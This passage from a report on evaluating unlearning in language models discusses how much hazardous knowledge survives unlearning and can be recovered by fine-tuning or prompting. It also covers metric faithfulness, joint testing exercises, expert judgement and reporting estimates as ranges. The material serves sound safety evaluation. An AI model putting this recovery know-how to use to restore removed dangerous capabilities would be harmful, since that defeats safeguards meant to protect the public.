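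The size of this effect depends on the overlap. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score 25 + 75k per cent. By this formula, the base model knows 52% of the answers, the unlearned model knows 49% after fine-tuning, and the never-exposed model knows 20%. If that 20% is spread evenly over the questions, whether or not the unlearned model still had the answers, the hidden share h satisfies

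1 − 0.49 = (1 − h)(1 − 0.20)

This gives h ≈ 0.37, or about 70% of the base model's knowledge. If the unlearned model already had every answer that the fine-tuning could supply, this share rises to 95%.

The hidden share could also be below 56%, because leftover fragments of knowledge might help the unlearned model learn new facts from the text faster than the never-exposed model. Damage from the unlearning could have the opposite effect by making the model learn less from the same text. The evaluator can narrow the range by testing both models on facts they can't learn from the fine-tuning text, as in the controls described earlier.

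A researcher judging the unlearning method needs the hidden share, which is probably between 56% and 95%. A developer's choice between the 15% and 95% figures depends on whether outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model.

### Testing the tests

If two evaluators have checked all this and still disagree, one of their tests may be faulty. They can find out directly by running both tests on models whose training history is known. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 metrics in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on facts about some of TOFU's invented authors, presenting the facts in different formats, and another 30 on similar text without those facts.

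They define a metric's faithfulness as the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than to one without it. A perfect metric has a faithfulness of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a faithfulness of 0.5.

Dorna and colleagues then tested whether each metric's verdict would last. They started with roughly 400 unlearned models, kept those that the metric judged to have forgotten the facts, and discarded any that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. Next they quantized the models, which shouldn't add knowledge, and measured whether the score rose. They also fine-tuned the models on the forgotten facts and compared them with a never-exposed model:

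relearning score = (gain of the never-exposed model) / (gain of the unlearned model), with a maximum of 1

A low value suggests the metric missed knowledge that was still in the model. The table gives some of the results. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any component is low.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
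| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model must see to complete it exactly | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | How strongly the model prefers right answers to wrong ones | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | How probable the model finds a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | How many words the model's answer shares with the right one | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
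| Membership inference (loss) | Whether the text looks like training data to the model | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Truth ratio was the best metric for telling models that had seen the facts from models that had not, but many models that passed it relearned the facts quickly. On ROUGE, a common metric, a model that had never seen the facts would score higher than one that had in about a fifth of comparisons. An evaluator using ROUGE could easily disagree with one using extraction strength, and the second evaluator's result would be more credible.

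The relearning score should be interpreted with some caution because it depends on the unlearning methods as well as the metric. If most methods only hide knowledge, every metric that passes them will score poorly.

These rankings may not apply to hazardous knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou consider TOFU closer to "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, than to removing a broad capability such as the one WMDP targets. The rankings also changed when *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar comparison of 13 metrics on a model that handles images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first and a version of ROUGE ranked second, whereas ROUGE had ranked eighth of 12 in the earlier study. Two other metrics were very stable but poor at separating models with the knowledge from those without it. Stability alone doesn't make a metric good, because a metric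 that hardly responds to anything will also look stable.

Evaluators who disagree about a biology model could each run their test on a base model and a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, without knowing which is which. If a test can't distinguish the two models, its result on the unlearned model deserves little weight.

Dorna and colleagues also show what can go wrong when evaluators combine different measures into a single grade. They ranked eight unlearning methods by combining forgetting, privacy and general usefulness. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, but another ranking procedure gave a very different order. A higher forgetting score was also not always better. The never-exposed model scored only 0.31 out of 1, below RMU's 0.47, because a model can do fairly well on some of these measures without having seen the facts.

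### Joint tests and exchanged questions

The three institutes could find out why their GSM8K results differed because they shared their code with one another. In a later exercise, the same international network tried to prevent such differences from the start. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on cybersecurity tasks. The teams first ran the tests with shared settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each varied different settings.

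Raising the randomness of the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit barely increased the number of tasks solved. The teams analysed the results with HiBayES, but they caution that they tested few variations and had limited statistical power.

The transcripts also showed that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, so the results weren't automatically invalid, but the scores may understate what the models could do. Two evaluators whose software had different faults could report different capabilities for the same model, and no statistical method would reveal why.

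The exercise also compared two language-model graders with human reviewers, on a separate set of tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The graders disagreed with the reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. Evaluators who use different graders should therefore exchange a sample of graded answers before they compare totals.

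They can also exchange whole test suites to find out whether the disagreement comes from the questions or from how the tests are run. Suppose evaluator A finds 31% on her own questions and evaluator B finds 54% on his. If A gets 52% on B's questions while B gets 33% on A's, the difference comes from the questions. If A gets 30% on B's questions while B gets 55% on A's, it comes from how B runs the tests, and A should look at his prompts and training settings. All four results can also go into a hierarchical model. For hazardous questions, the evaluators may prefer to run each other's models on their own secure systems so that the questions never leave those systems.

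### When experts have to judge

Some disagreements remain because nobody can run the decisive test. The developer may hold the only copy of the weights, or a model never exposed to the dangerous material may cost too much to train. Evaluators then have to rely on expert judgement, which they can collect more or less carefully.

Experts should first agree on exactly what they are estimating, such as the R that a skilled team could reach with 1,000 biology texts and $10,000 of computing. Each should then write down a best estimate and a range before hearing the others' answers, since people tend to follow whoever speaks first. After discussing their reasons, they can revise their answers privately. Outside experts can also improve a test before anyone runs it, as METR's recommendations did for OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

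Some fields, including nuclear safety, give more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. Unlearning researchers could create such questions quite easily. They could ask the experts to predict a range for how far each of several filtered or unlearned models will recover within a stated budget, then run the tests and see whose ranges contained the results.

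Averaging is easier to defend for expert judgements than for elicitation results, because an expert can err in either direction. The experts' probability distributions should be averaged so that the combined estimate preserves their disagreement. If one expert is confident that R is below 20% and another that it is above 80%, a single estimate of 50% is a value that neither believes. Even if experts are doubtful, the estimate should not fall below a recovery that someone has confirmed on fresh questions.

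### Reporting a range

If evaluators still disagree after all this, the estimate should be a range, with a reason for each end. The best confirmed result gives the lower end. For a recovery test, the base model's score after the same fine-tuning is a reasonable upper end, since unlearning is unlikely to leave a model knowing more than before. For prompts nobody has tried, the fine-tuned score can serve as a cautious upper end, but it isn't a guaranteed limit because Che and colleagues found exceptions.

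In the invented example, the evaluator might write, "Prompts recovered 15% of the base model's capability, and we can't rule out that better prompts would recover up to about 95%. Fine-tuning on the stated texts recovered 95%." Readers can then see which figure applies to them and what evidence would change it. The evaluator should also list the attacks that failed, since a range based on three weak prompts deserves less trust than one based on fifty strong ones.

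The range matters more when there is a safety threshold. Luettgau and colleagues point out that if a developer sets a limit of 25% correct answers, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% warrant almost the same concern, although only the second exceeds it. They recommend basing decisions on probability. For example, a developer could withhold the weights if there is more than a 10% chance that the recoverable capability exceeds the limit.

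Evaluators often don't need to agree for the developer to make a decision. If one thinks fine-tuning would recover 60% of a dangerous capability and the other thinks 95%, a developer who would withhold the weights at anything above 30% would withhold them either way. If the estimates are 15% and 60%, the disagreement affects the decision, and the next test should be the one most likely to show which estimate is wrong.
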